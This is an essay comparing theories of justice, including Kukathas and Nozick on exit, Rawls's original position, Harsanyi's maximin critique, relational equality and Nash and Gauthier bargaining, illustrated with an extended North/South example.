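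Many liberals of Kukathas's time wanted to give minority cultures special rights and require them to respect their members' individual liberties. Kukathas rejects both policies. Norton observes that most liberals think the freedoms of association and exit are necessary, but that Kukathas is unusual in thinking them sufficient. The consequences can be harsh, and Kukathas accepted in the 1997 essay "Cultural Toleration" that a liberal society would tolerate groups that leave children illiterate or deny them conventional medical care.

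A more recent defence of voluntary cooperation relies less on rights. *Meet the Players*, the opening chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, imagines Alice telling Bob that a change will benefit her more than it harms him. Bob will resist. If each expects the other to use force, both have a reason to strike first, and they may start a fight that neither wanted. The chapter therefore recommends changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own standards. By that test, neither the plan nor the pact would qualify as a replacement for separate rule. The chapter also predicts that people's values will drift further apart, and that artificial minds will differ from human ones, until comparing their welfare makes little sense.

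The chapter also holds that a right to cooperate means little without a right to refuse. Like Kukathas's theory, this view depends on people being able to refuse and leave.

### Can people really leave?

In *Illiberal liberals*, Glod defends tolerating illiberal groups as long as they don't lock in members who want to leave. But poverty and ignorance can also keep members from leaving.

Children are the hardest case, because they never chose their community. Susan Moller Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that girls in many traditional groups receive less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to see themselves as subordinate. So the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Nozick accepts that children must somehow learn about the alternatives to their own community. He also sees why parents might object to their children learning about,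 for example, a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

For adults, the main problem is what they lose by leaving a group. Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) separates these losses into three kinds. Someone who leaves a church necessarily loses its sacraments, and no government can prevent that. Former friends may stop calling, which is their right. But a group may also take away a person's livelihood, and Barry thinks the state should intervene in that case. A Hutterite colony, a Christian community that holds all property in common, expelled men who had changed their religion. Canada's Supreme Court ruled against the men in 1970, and they left with no share of what they had helped to build.

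Kukathas can reply that a choice is still free when it means giving up a lot. An employer who doubles your salary gives you more to lose by resigning, but doesn't imprison you. But a state could use the same defence. Nozick himself remarks that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America justified the practices of tsarist Russia. He proposes that people insist, before they join, on a contract that compensates them if the community changes. That helps careful adults, but people born in the community never had the chance to negotiate one.

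Exit is also a poor way to protect someone who wants to stay. A villager who comes to doubt one doctrine may have to either hide that doubt or leave home. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that his theory does not adequately protect it.

A person who leaves one community also needs another that will accept them, and the freedom to associate includes the freedom to turn people away. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes white people who form an association to shun a family on racial grounds, and who also shun any white person who refuses to join in. Each member does only what an individual may do, but together they can maintain something like apartheid. Nozick accepts a milder version of this result. He says that if nearly everyone prefers communist communities and no others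 survive, the remaining dissenter has to conform, but nobody has violated that person's rights. He would even let people sell themselves into slavery, which means a person can freely give up the freedom to leave.

### Rivers and stolen land

People cannot escape harm from a community they never joined by leaving it. Suppose tanneries in one community, North, pollute a river that another community, South, drinks from. South's people could move away, but then North would in effect be deciding where they live. *Meet the Players* points out that most people's activities are not strongly connected to most other people's. This is true of much trade, but not of shared rivers or infectious diseases.

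Nozick would count serious pollution as a violation of South's rights. Activities that only might cause harm, such as keeping a lake behind a weak dam, are harder cases. He holds that people may forbid a risky activity for their own security if they compensate those they restrict for the disadvantages the ban causes. He accepts that a society that detained people merely for being dangerous might therefore have to house them somewhere as pleasant as a resort hotel. But somebody must judge the risk and set the compensation, and North and South would each prefer to do it themselves.

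Suppose next that North is richer because its people's grandparents seized South's best land. Nozick's theory then gives North no defence, because just holdings need a just history. He has no worked-out principle for repairing past injustice and doesn't know how far back it should reach. He suggests that where records are poor, a rough rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, though he grants that this particular rule may be implausible. That rule would favour the pact. He even allows that past injustices might require a more extensive state in the short run.

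Nozick concedes that nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfers unless it is clear that past injustice could not justify the scheme. This is a large concession, because few countries have so clean a history. The Foresight Institute's approach handles stolen land less well than Nozick's theory does. It permits only changes that make nobody worse off, and returning the land would make North worse off, so North would keep it.

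### Who guards the exits?

Not every community can be trusted to enforce its own members' right to leave. Nozick has a central authority enforce it, which would also stop communities from invading one another and settle their disputes. This authority would have to decide whether a doctor who trained at a commune's expense may leave the next day, and what departing members may take with them. Kukathas says less about such an authority. The Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) reports that he sympathises with some forms of anarchism but doesn't rule out every role for the state.

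The authority need not impose one way of life, but it does bring back compulsion. How much depends on how far it goes to make leaving possible. If it only stops communities from physically confining people, local rulers can keep them in by other means. If it also makes sure that girls go to school and that departing members get a fair share of the property, it must inspect communities, overrule their customs and raise money to pay for this. Barry's position leads towards an ordinary liberal state. Kukathas avoids that only by accepting that some people will be unable to use their right to leave.

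The authority could also come to dominate the communities it protects. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* recommends dividing power among institutions that check one another and giving each official only as much as the job requires. Nozick likewise refers readers to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. These controls are especially important because people can move between communities but can't leave the authority that oversees them all. A democrat would want to give people a vote on how the authority uses its power, but Nozick denies that they have any general right to a say in the decisions that affect them.

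## The case for putting fairness and equal standing first

Unlike Nozick, Rawls gives everyone a right to a say in political decisions, and counts it among a few *basic liberties* that a society may not give up for any economic gain. He does not include the right Nozick most wants to protect, the right to own and trade productive property without limit. In his theory, *justice as fairness*, equal basic liberties come first, then fair opportunity, then the prospects of the worst off, and finally total welfare.

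### The original position

Rawls asks what principles people would agree to if nobody could tilt the agreement in their own favour. He imagines a meeting of representatives who must choose principles for their society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy. Each wants to do as well as possible for the one citizen they represent, but a *veil of ignorance* hides who that citizen is. The representatives know general facts about economics and psychology, but not the citizen's class, talents, religion or goals, or even whether the religion has many followers or few. Rawls calls this situation the *original position*.

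Since the representatives can't aim at goals they don't know, they try to secure *primary goods*, which are useful for almost any goals. These include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. The representatives choose from a short list of traditional theories, including several forms of utilitarianism, and their choice is final.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Rawls uses the imagined meeting to work out what follows from convictions that people already hold, for instance that being born rich is no reason to have more rights. Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made can't bind anybody, but Rawls didn't mean it to. Someone who doesn't share those convictions has little reason to care what people at the meeting would agree to.

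Rawls argues that the representatives would choose two principles. In the revised form that Rawls (1981) gives in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, they are roughly these:

1. Every citizen is entitled to the same "fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties, and it must be one that all citizens can have at once.
2. Social and economic inequalities must come with positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

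The last requirement is the *difference principle*. Suppose equal pay would give everyone an income of 10. Higher pay for scarce skills would raise output, giving the poorest 12 and the richest 30. Still higher pay at the top would give the richest 60 but leave the poorest with 11. Under the difference principle, we should choose the second economy, because the poorest get more there than in either of the others.

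Rawls gives the first principle strict priority over the second. A government may not deny a group the vote to stop its members from blocking policies that are good for growth, or conscript soldiers in a discriminatory way to minimize disruption. This holds even when the people who lose the liberty would themselves gain the money. A basic liberty may be limited only for the sake of other basic liberties. Rawls applies this rule only to societies that are able to establish the liberties effectively. He later put a further principle ahead of the first, requiring that people have enough to understand and use their liberties, so relieving a famine can take priority over holding an election.

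Rawls gives this priority to specific liberties, not to liberty in general: freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. He keeps the list short because every addition risks weakening the protection of the rest. It includes a right to personal property, but not a right to own factories or to share in controlling them. Each society must decide between capitalism and socialism later, when it knows more about its circumstances.

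Rawls also worried that money could make equal political rights worthless. Only so many people can be heard in politics, so the rich can crowd out the poor even when everyone has a vote. He therefore required that people have roughly equal access to the political process, which might mean paying for campaigns with public money. He didn't make a similar guarantee for religious freedom, because the state would then have to give more to believers whose faith demands pilgrimages or cathedrals, and he expected people whose religions cost less to resent it.

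The difference principle favours the compulsory sharing pact between North and South, at least if welfare is a fair guide to primary goods. But Rawls designed his principles for a single society that people enter by birth and leave by death. Nozick and Kukathas let people escape bad terms by moving elsewhere. Rawls assumes they can't, so the terms have to be acceptable to everyone who must live under them.

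### Why liberty comes first

Rawls's main example is freedom of conscience. A representative could accept principles that let a majority restrict minority religions, hoping that the citizen they represent belongs to the majority. If the citizen belongs to a minority instead, they may have to hide or abandon what they hold most sacred. Rawls thinks anyone who took this gamble would not understand what a religious or moral conviction is.

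Rawls admits that, strictly speaking, this is not an argument. A critic may insist that enough money would make up for some risk to any interest, even one's religion. Rawls concedes that this would be an impasse, and he can only ask the critic to judge whether his theory as a whole fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society. A milder critic could agree that freedom of conscience matters enormously and still deny that it outweighs every possible economic gain.

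The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a similar doubt in "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority" (1973). Some people care little about politics and might accept authoritarian government in return for a large rise in prosperity. Hart didn't see why self-interest, even behind a veil of ignorance, would rule that out.

Hart also pointed out that liberties conflict with one another. *A Theory of Justice* had called for the most extensive total system of basic liberties, but people often can't tell which system is more extensive. A debate where people speak in turn clearly allows more useful speech than a shouting match, but it is much less clear whether a country has more liberty when newspapers may print anything about private people or when libel law restricts them.

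Rawls accepted that Hart had found two serious gaps. To fill the first, he based the priority of liberty on an ideal of the citizen instead of on self-interest. In this ideal, citizens have two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. The basic liberties protect the conditions people need to develop and use both powers.

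To fill the second gap, Rawls replaced "the most extensive" liberties with "fully adequate" ones, and ranked conflicting claims by how much they matter to the two powers. The law may therefore forbid libelling a private person, which does not help citizens judge their institutions, but it must protect arguments for revolution, which do, until they become incitement to imminent violence. Rawls also distinguished regulating a liberty from restricting it. For example, a town council may regulate speech by limiting every speech to five minutes, but it may not restrict speech by banning speeches in favour of one religion.

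The new wording makes strict priority easier to defend. If the first principle demanded as much liberty as possible, a society would have to secure every possible increase in liberty before spending anything on the poor, whereas an adequate scheme of liberties can be completed. But judging what is adequate brings back some of the weighing that Rawls hoped to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of hate speech, where free expression conflicts with people's security, and limits on campaign donations, where it conflicts with political equality. Rawls forbids a society to trade liberty for money, but it must still weigh one liberty against another. He has no formula for doing so, and reasonable people will disagree about such cases. His answer to Hart's apolitical citizen also depends on an ideal that this citizen may not share.

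### Choosing by the worst case

Harsanyi used a thought experiment much like the original position before Rawls did. In his version, the person choosing has an equal chance of being each member of society and maximises expected utility, so they prefer the society with the highest average utility. Rawls's representatives instead follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that this is irrational. Someone in New York who followed the rule would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago and take a tedious one at home because the plane might crash, no matter how unlikely a crash was or how good the Chicago job was.

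Rawls himself discusses a lottery that shows the problem with the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. In one version, the first ticket pays either nothing or $100, and the second pays either one cent or $1. The maximin rule favors the second ticket because it pays at least a cent. But if the chances are even, the second ticket is worth about 50 cents on average and the first is worth $50.

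Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad guide. He thought it made sense when three conditions hold: people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is good enough that they care little about getting more, and the alternatives could be intolerable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the lottery, you will die without one cent, so you should take the ticket that guarantees it. Rawls held that the representatives are in a similar position, since they choose once, for a whole lifetime, and a utilitarian society might take away the freedom of the citizens they represent.

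Harsanyi argues that no one can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. You would be foolish to refuse both, and your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. Similarly, people who always guard against the worst behave as if it were almost certain. Assuming equal chances is also morally justified, because it gives every person's interests the same weight.

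Harsanyi has the stronger argument here, and Rawls later said that the missing probabilities played only a minor part in his own. The other two conditions are harder to dismiss. But if a cent makes the difference between life and death, someone who maximises expected utility will also take the cent, since staying alive has far more utility than $100. Harsanyi thinks maximin gives sensible advice only in cases like this, where it roughly agrees with expected utility maximisation. So the dispute is about whether losing a basic liberty is so bad that no ordinary gain could justify the risk, and decision theory can't settle that. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) likewise traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, with Rawls's model expressing autonomy and reciprocity and Harsanyi's expressing impersonal concern for everyone.

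### The strains of commitment

Rawls has another argument, which *The Strains of Commitment* treats as independent of maximin. People can't honestly promise to uphold an arrangement if they know they might be unable to, even though they may gamble on one they would hate. A representative who agrees to maximise total welfare must consider that their citizen may live in South under the single plan, with a welfare of 2 so that North can have 14. If the citizen couldn't willingly support that arrangement, the representative has agreed in bad faith.

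Harsanyi replies that better-off people would have complaints too. Suppose a society of 100 people could either give everyone 10 units or give 99 people 50 and one person 9. The difference principle requires the equal arrangement, although it leaves 99 people with 40 fewer units each and gives the other person only one more. That person seems unlikely to find the unequal arrangement more of a strain than the others would find the equal one. Rawls had set such examples aside in *A Theory of Justice* because he didn't expect gaps like these to arise in an open and competitive economy.

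Harsanyi also imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. He argues that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, not a doctor's choices, but a public health service is an institution and needs rules for such cases. Rawls thought that giving priority to whoever benefits more treats the other person as a mere means. Harsanyi answers that refusing people a resource they never owned does not use them as a means. If it did, he argues, letting the first patient die so that the second could live a few more months would be worse.

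The strains of commitment are therefore a strong reason to reject principles that might take away people's freedom or leave them destitute, but a much weaker reason to prefer the difference principle to a mixed rule that guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunity and a decent minimum, and then maximises average welfare. Rawls accepted that maximin reasoning doesn't rule out this mixed rule, which many participants in later experiments preferred. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) instead defends the priority of the worst off as a rule for sharing, without relying on maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. The most appealing reason of this kind is reciprocity. Nobody deserves to be born with rare talents, so those who benefit from them can best justify their advantages to people with less by pointing out that they gain too.

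### Living by someone else's grace

Suppose North has complete power over South and uses it well. It runs South's schools, hospitals and courts and shares resources generously, so that everyone in both communities has a welfare of 10. The total is 20 and everyone is equally well off, so by any welfarist standard this arrangement is better than the plan, separate rule or the pact. But South's people have no vote and nobody to appeal to, and North could stop sharing at any time.

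Rawls would object that South lacks equal political liberties, even though everyone is doing well. Pettit would compare South to a slave with a kindly master. His argument for the comparison starts from Berlin's claim that prisoners can't make themselves free by ceasing to want to leave. In "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference" (2011), Pettit argues that they can't make themselves free by charming the jailer either. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a Southern editor could become free by flattering North's governor until he left the newspaper alone. But the editor would only have adapted to the governor's power, as the contented prisoner has adapted to the cell. Pettit concludes that the editor is free only if the governor has no power to interfere at will.

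Thomas Simpson argued in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that this asks for too much, because a large enough group of citizens could always join together to oppress someone, and no constitution can remove that power entirely. But a governor who already commands the police is a more immediate threat than neighbours who would first have to organise, and Pettit's argument works best against established power of this kind.

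Elizabeth Anderson would object to North's rule for a somewhat different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes egalitarians who want people to have equal shares of some good from *relational egalitarians*, who want people to live together as equals, without hierarchy or exploitation. Anderson defended relational equality in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), arguing that egalitarians should aim to end oppression, which people impose on one another.

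Her target was *luck egalitarianism*. Richard Arneson, one of the philosophers she criticised, describes it in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) as the aim of removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Anderson argues that this view is too harsh on careless people, since under it an uninsured driver who causes a crash has no claim to rescue. She also thinks it insults the people it helps. As an example, she imagines a state board writing to lonely people to say how sad it is that nobody wants their company, and offering them goods as consolation.

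South's people receive far more than consolation, but as dependants. They can ask for a new hospital, but they have no standing to demand one or to make North explain a refusal. Anderson's complaint could also remain after Pettit's was resolved. If a new constitution gave South equal votes and effective courts, North could no longer interfere at will. But Northerners might still treat Southerners' opinions as childish and refuse to eat beside them, in which case the two groups would not live as equals.

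Suppose that under joint government both communities would have a welfare of 8. A welfarist will ask why everyone should give up two units to change who governs. If everyone prefers North's rule, Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies, and Chang would let South waive its claim to equality. If South can end the arrangement whenever it likes, North no longer rules at will, and Pettit has little reason to object. But if South can't end it, one generation has given away the standing of all its descendants. North's kindness does not make that trade reasonable, because nobody can promise that later rulers will be kind.

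### How much should equals get?

Equal standing gives less guidance on how to divide goods. Anderson holds that citizens must always have access to what they need to function as equals, such as health care, education and a decent income. Once everyone has that, she finds further inequality of income much less troubling. She also rejects the difference principle because it could require people just above the bottom to make large sacrifices for trifling gains to those below them.

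Suppose North and South govern themselves jointly as equals and then discover oil. They could split the money equally, give more to South because it is poorer, or spend it wherever it does the most good. Each choice may leave everyone with enough to live as an equal. Anderson can demand that nobody use the money to buy political power and that both communities have a real say in the decision. But the citizens can't work out how to vote just from knowing that they are equals. A similar difficulty arises with two communities that have never met. Neither could oppress or look down on the other, yet many people would think it mattered if one was rich and the other was starving.

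Some people also cannot live as social equals, whatever help they get. Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* give the example of people with terminal conditions and suggest that Anderson should accept humanitarian reasons to care for them that have nothing to do with equality. That seems right, but then a theory of equal standing needs a separate concern for welfare. Anderson and Pettit show why a large share is not enough when it depends on someone's favour, but a society still needs something like Rawls's second principle, or a welfarist rule, to decide how large the shares should be.

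### Who counts as a member

Rawls holds that people are full and equal members of society if and only if they have the two moral powers to a minimum degree. Above that minimum, greater talent gives nobody higher standing. This requirement leaves out people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Harsanyi imagines a treatment that would help one such person slightly but is so expensive that many others would have to go without higher education, and he argues that the difference principle would require society to provide the treatment. Rawls avoids the case by assuming that every member can cooperate throughout a complete life, so his principles don't settle what a society owes to those who can't.

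The same condition might admit some members who are not human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither moral power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a non-sentient AI system could in principle be a person in Rawls's sense. They don't believe that current systems have the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in. A society could exclude such systems by adding sentience to Rawls's conception of the person or by abandoning that conception. But Rawls wanted a conception that people with different religions and philosophies could share, and a sentience requirement would tie it to a disputed view of what matters morally. A society could also give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons and rethink what the two kinds of person owe each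 other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last option, because artificial persons could differ greatly from humans in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. For example, equal voting rights would make little sense for a system that could make a thousand copies of itself before an election.

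## The case for bargaining to mutual advantage

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, nobody can use a strong position to bargain for more, because nobody knows what their position is. A tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes does without the veil. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in constant fear of one another, so even the strongest would gain by agreeing to keep the peace. His modern heirs hold that a just order is one that self-interested people would accept even when they know their own positions, because each gains from it.

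This approach requires less of people than Rawls's does. North need not love South, share its religion or care about its poor, as long as North can see that it would gain from a deal. But whether North would gain depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the negotiation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the choice of this starting position as one of the two basic elements of any social contract theory, along with an account of the people who make the contract.

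The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts from anarchy, where people put effort into raiding one another and guarding what they have until nobody can gain by doing more of either. They can then agree to disarm and respect one another's holdings, which spares everyone the effort of fighting. But those who raid well begin the negotiation with more, and Buchanan admits that the weak might agree to something like slavery.

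### Splitting the gains

Under separate rule, North has 9 and South has 3. The single plan raises the total to 16 but leaves South with 2, so South would refuse it. If North can pass welfare to South unit for unit, for instance by sending goods, the two communities can adopt the plan and both do better than under separate rule. They can then argue about how to split the extra 4.

Nash (1950) proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* that rational parties will choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If North gets *x*, the product is (*x* − 9)(13 − *x*). A split of 12 and 4 gives 3 × 1 = 3, while a split of 11 and 5 gives 2 × 2 = 4, the maximum. South's 5 is less than the 6 it would get from the compulsory sharing pact, but North would veto that pact because North does better under separate rule.

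Nash derived his rule from four axioms. In the version given by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they are roughly these:

1. *Pareto optimality*: no other available agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
3. *Scale invariance*: the result doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utility scale.
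4. *Contraction independence*: if some agreements become unavailable, but not the one the parties would have chosen, they still choose it.

To see why these lead to the product, choose units so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each of them 1. No available agreement has a total above 2, because combining a small chance of it with a large chance of the 1-each agreement would give a product above 1. Next, add imaginary agreements to make the set symmetrical while keeping the highest total at 2. Pareto optimality and symmetry now select 1 each, and by contraction independence the parties still choose this when the imaginary agreements are removed. Because of scale invariance, Nash, unlike Harsanyi, does not have to compare one party's welfare with the other's.

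Nash also let the parties agree on a lottery. Even if North couldn't transfer anything, a coin toss between the single plan and the sharing pact would give North an average of 11 and South an average of 4, so both have reason to prefer it to separate rule. But after the toss, the loser would wish it had kept separate rule, and somebody would have to enforce the deal.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reached a different rule by replacing contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom requires that new opportunities never hurt one side if they leave the other side's best hope unchanged. A side's best hope is the most it could get from a deal the other would still accept.

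Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose two parties can choose a compromise that gives each a gain of 7.5, either party's ideal, which gives that party 10 and the other nothing, or a lottery among these. Nash's rule selects the compromise. An invention then allows a new agreement that gives the first party 10 and the second 7. The most each party could gain is still 10, but Nash's rule selects the new agreement, so the second party's gain falls from 7.5 to 7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Each therefore gets 7.5 before the invention and about 7.7 after it, through a lottery.

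Both rules give less to a party that is more averse to risk. Kıbrıs imagines a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and wants to keep a high tariff on European goods. If both sides are neutral about risk, both rules set the tariff at half the maximum. If the country is more averse to risk, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to a third of the maximum and Kalai and Smorodinsky's to 38%. This is a sensible forecast, since a party that fears failure will settle for less. It is harder to defend as advice to an arbitrator, because poor people often have the most to fear from a failed negotiation.

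The starting point matters much more than the choice between the rules. North and South can ignore that choice, because both rules give 11 and 5 when welfare can be transferred freely between them.

### What a threat is worth

Nash's first paper assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) dropped that assumption. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then share what they gain by agreeing instead of carrying out those threats.

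Suppose North could dam a river, at a cost of 4 to South and 1 to itself. The disagreement point becomes 8 for North and −1 for South. A deal worth 16 now adds 9 units, and splitting those equally gives North 12.5 and South 3.5. North gets 1.5 more than it would if it couldn't build the dam, even though it never builds it.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games* that when welfare is transferable, each party gets half the total, plus or minus half the difference between their disagreement payoffs. The dam raises that difference from 6 to 9, and any threat increases a party's share if it would hurt the other party more than the one making it. If the dam would reduce South's payoff by 6, North would get 13.5 and South 2.5. South would then do worse than if North had left it alone, although both sides would still "gain" over the disagreement point.

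Nash assumed that the parties could bind themselves to their threats. Without that assumption, North might not build the dam after the talks failed, since building it would only cost North more. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same parties meet repeatedly, as neighbouring communities usually do.

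Some theorists would still call the split of 12.5 and 3.5 fair. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, defend the same formula as a rule for an arbitrator to use, citing principles of efficiency, fairness and stability. Under this rule, the parties first share the maximum total equally, and then the strategically weaker one compensates the stronger. The rule is impartial in that it would favour South in the same way if South had the dam. But Rawls denied that a rule that gives people what their threats can win is a conception of justice at all, and South has good reason to agree.

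### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to keep the bargaining but remove the threats. He adopts a *proviso*, adapted from Nozick's reading of Locke, that nobody may better themselves by worsening the situation of others. He has people start negotiating from what they would have if everyone had obeyed this proviso, rather than from Buchanan's starting point or the threat point.

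Gauthier's rule for the bargain itself compares how much each side gives up from its first claim, as a share of its possible gain. North first claims 13, which would leave South no better off than under separate rule, and South claims 7. If each gives up half of its possible gain of 4, they reach 11 and 5 again. With two parties, this rule always gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

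The proviso can also apply to past actions. Suppose that under separate rule North robs South's barges, so that North gains 2 and South loses 3. Without the robberies, North would have 7 and South 6, and the bargain would start from those amounts. The table applies the same rule to a total of 16 in each case.

| Starting point | North without a deal | South without a deal | North's share | South's share |
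|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule as it is | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| North can threaten to build the dam | 8 | −1 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Each can make the same threat | 4 | −2 | 11 | 5 |
| Separate rule without the robberies | 7 | 6 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

A follower of Buchanan will ask why North should accept the last row when it could have the second. Gauthier answers that South would have no reason to keep terms it accepted under coercion once the coercion stopped. This is a good answer if coercion takes a lot of effort and North wants to end it. But North may be able to maintain the threat for generations with little effort, and then self-interest gives it no reason to obey the proviso. The proviso seems to be a plausible moral commitment that Gauthier brings to the bargain.

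Egalitarians complain that the proviso is too weak. It forbids taking from others but not refusing to help them, so if North was born on better land, North keeps the whole advantage. The proviso also permits some harms. On Gauthier's account, people who dump waste in a river don't violate it if they would gain just as much with nobody living downstream, although the downstream costs count once the two groups trade or cooperate.

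### Keeping the bargain

Self-interested people may also break an agreement after making it. Suppose that North and South get 3 each if both keep a truce and 1 each if both raid. If only one raids, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each community does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so two selfish communities will both raid and get 1 each.

Gauthier argued that people benefit from being disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition. This requires them to be able to tell who can be trusted. They must be at least "translucent" to one another, as Koons (1994) puts it in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. In a society of such people, a trustworthy person gets a payoff of 3 when read correctly and 1 when misread, while a cheat gets 1 when read correctly and 4 when misread. With these payoffs, a trustworthy person does better than a cheat if people judge one another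 correctly more than 60% of the time.

A sceptic will say that a trustworthy person should still cheat when cheating would benefit them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier's later essays replaced the idea that rational people maximise their own utility with one based on Pareto-optimal cooperation. That answers the sceptic, but it gives up much of his original aim of persuading people who accept the ordinary theory of self-interest.

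The economist Ken Binmore thinks no new theory of rationality is necessary. People deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish cheats by refusing to cooperate later. But repetition makes a vast number of arrangements stable, and people have to settle on one. Ślepowroński (2025), in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, illustrates this with Binmore's Meeting Game. Adam and Eve get 4 and 2 if they fail to meet. Three possible meeting places would give them 28 and 26, 34 and 22, or 40 and 18. The first gives equal gains and the last gives the highest total. The second has the largest product of gains, 600 against 576 for each of the others, so Nash's rule selects it.

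Binmore believes people evolved a sense of fairness to make such choices quickly. It works like a small original position, in which each person considers what they would agree to if they might turn out to be either party. He thinks it began with families sharing food as insurance against bad luck in hunting. He expects it to favour equal gains when there is no outside enforcer. But people need some rate for comparing Adam's gains with Eve's, and in Binmore's theory culture sets that rate. He expects the rate to drift until the "fair" result matches what plain bargaining would have produced, so that bargaining power again shapes the result.

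Ślepowroński adds that a habit that evolved in small groups may not work for a whole nation. He also says that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, and recommends using it alongside them.

### People with nothing to offer

Suppose there is a third community, East, whose people are too ill to work and too weak to threaten anyone. Nobody gains by making a deal with East, so East gets nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman adopt a similar result as an axiom: a player's position has zero value if their actions never affect anyone's payoff and their own payoff is always zero. The axiom is a reasonable way to measure strength in a game, but a theory of justice that adopted it would be alarming.

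Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Defenders can point out that anyone may fall ill, so healthy people have a reason to insure one another, but that reason doesn't extend to people already known to be ill. Future generations have a similar problem, because they can't benefit people who died before they were born. Gauthier relied on generations overlapping, so that the old can always bargain with the young, but those bargains may not cover a harm that takes 200 years to appear.

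If some Northerners care about East, they can still use part of their own bargaining power on its behalf. East then depends on their continued goodwill, which Pettit and Anderson would object to, but it does get something from the bargain.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studies mutually beneficial bargains that people can make because their moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better. The trade helps animals even though they have nothing to offer Paul, because Victoria can offer him something on their behalf.

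People with opposing aims can both gain from a trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both admire. Both can prefer this trade even if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then value the two original donations together as much as a single $500 donation to their own side, and would prefer the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaigners.

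Such trades are rare, partly because they require trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating meat in secret and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. Receipts and deposits can help with the first problem, but Ord thinks contract law can't help with the second. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord thinks this could destroy a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts it would make things worse than having no moral trade, because people would stop making offers if it did.

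### Dividing the future

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, applies moral trade on the scale of galaxies. It argues that people are unlikely to come to share one moral view and that compromise is more promising. For example, most people might want a much better version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then get nearly everything it values.

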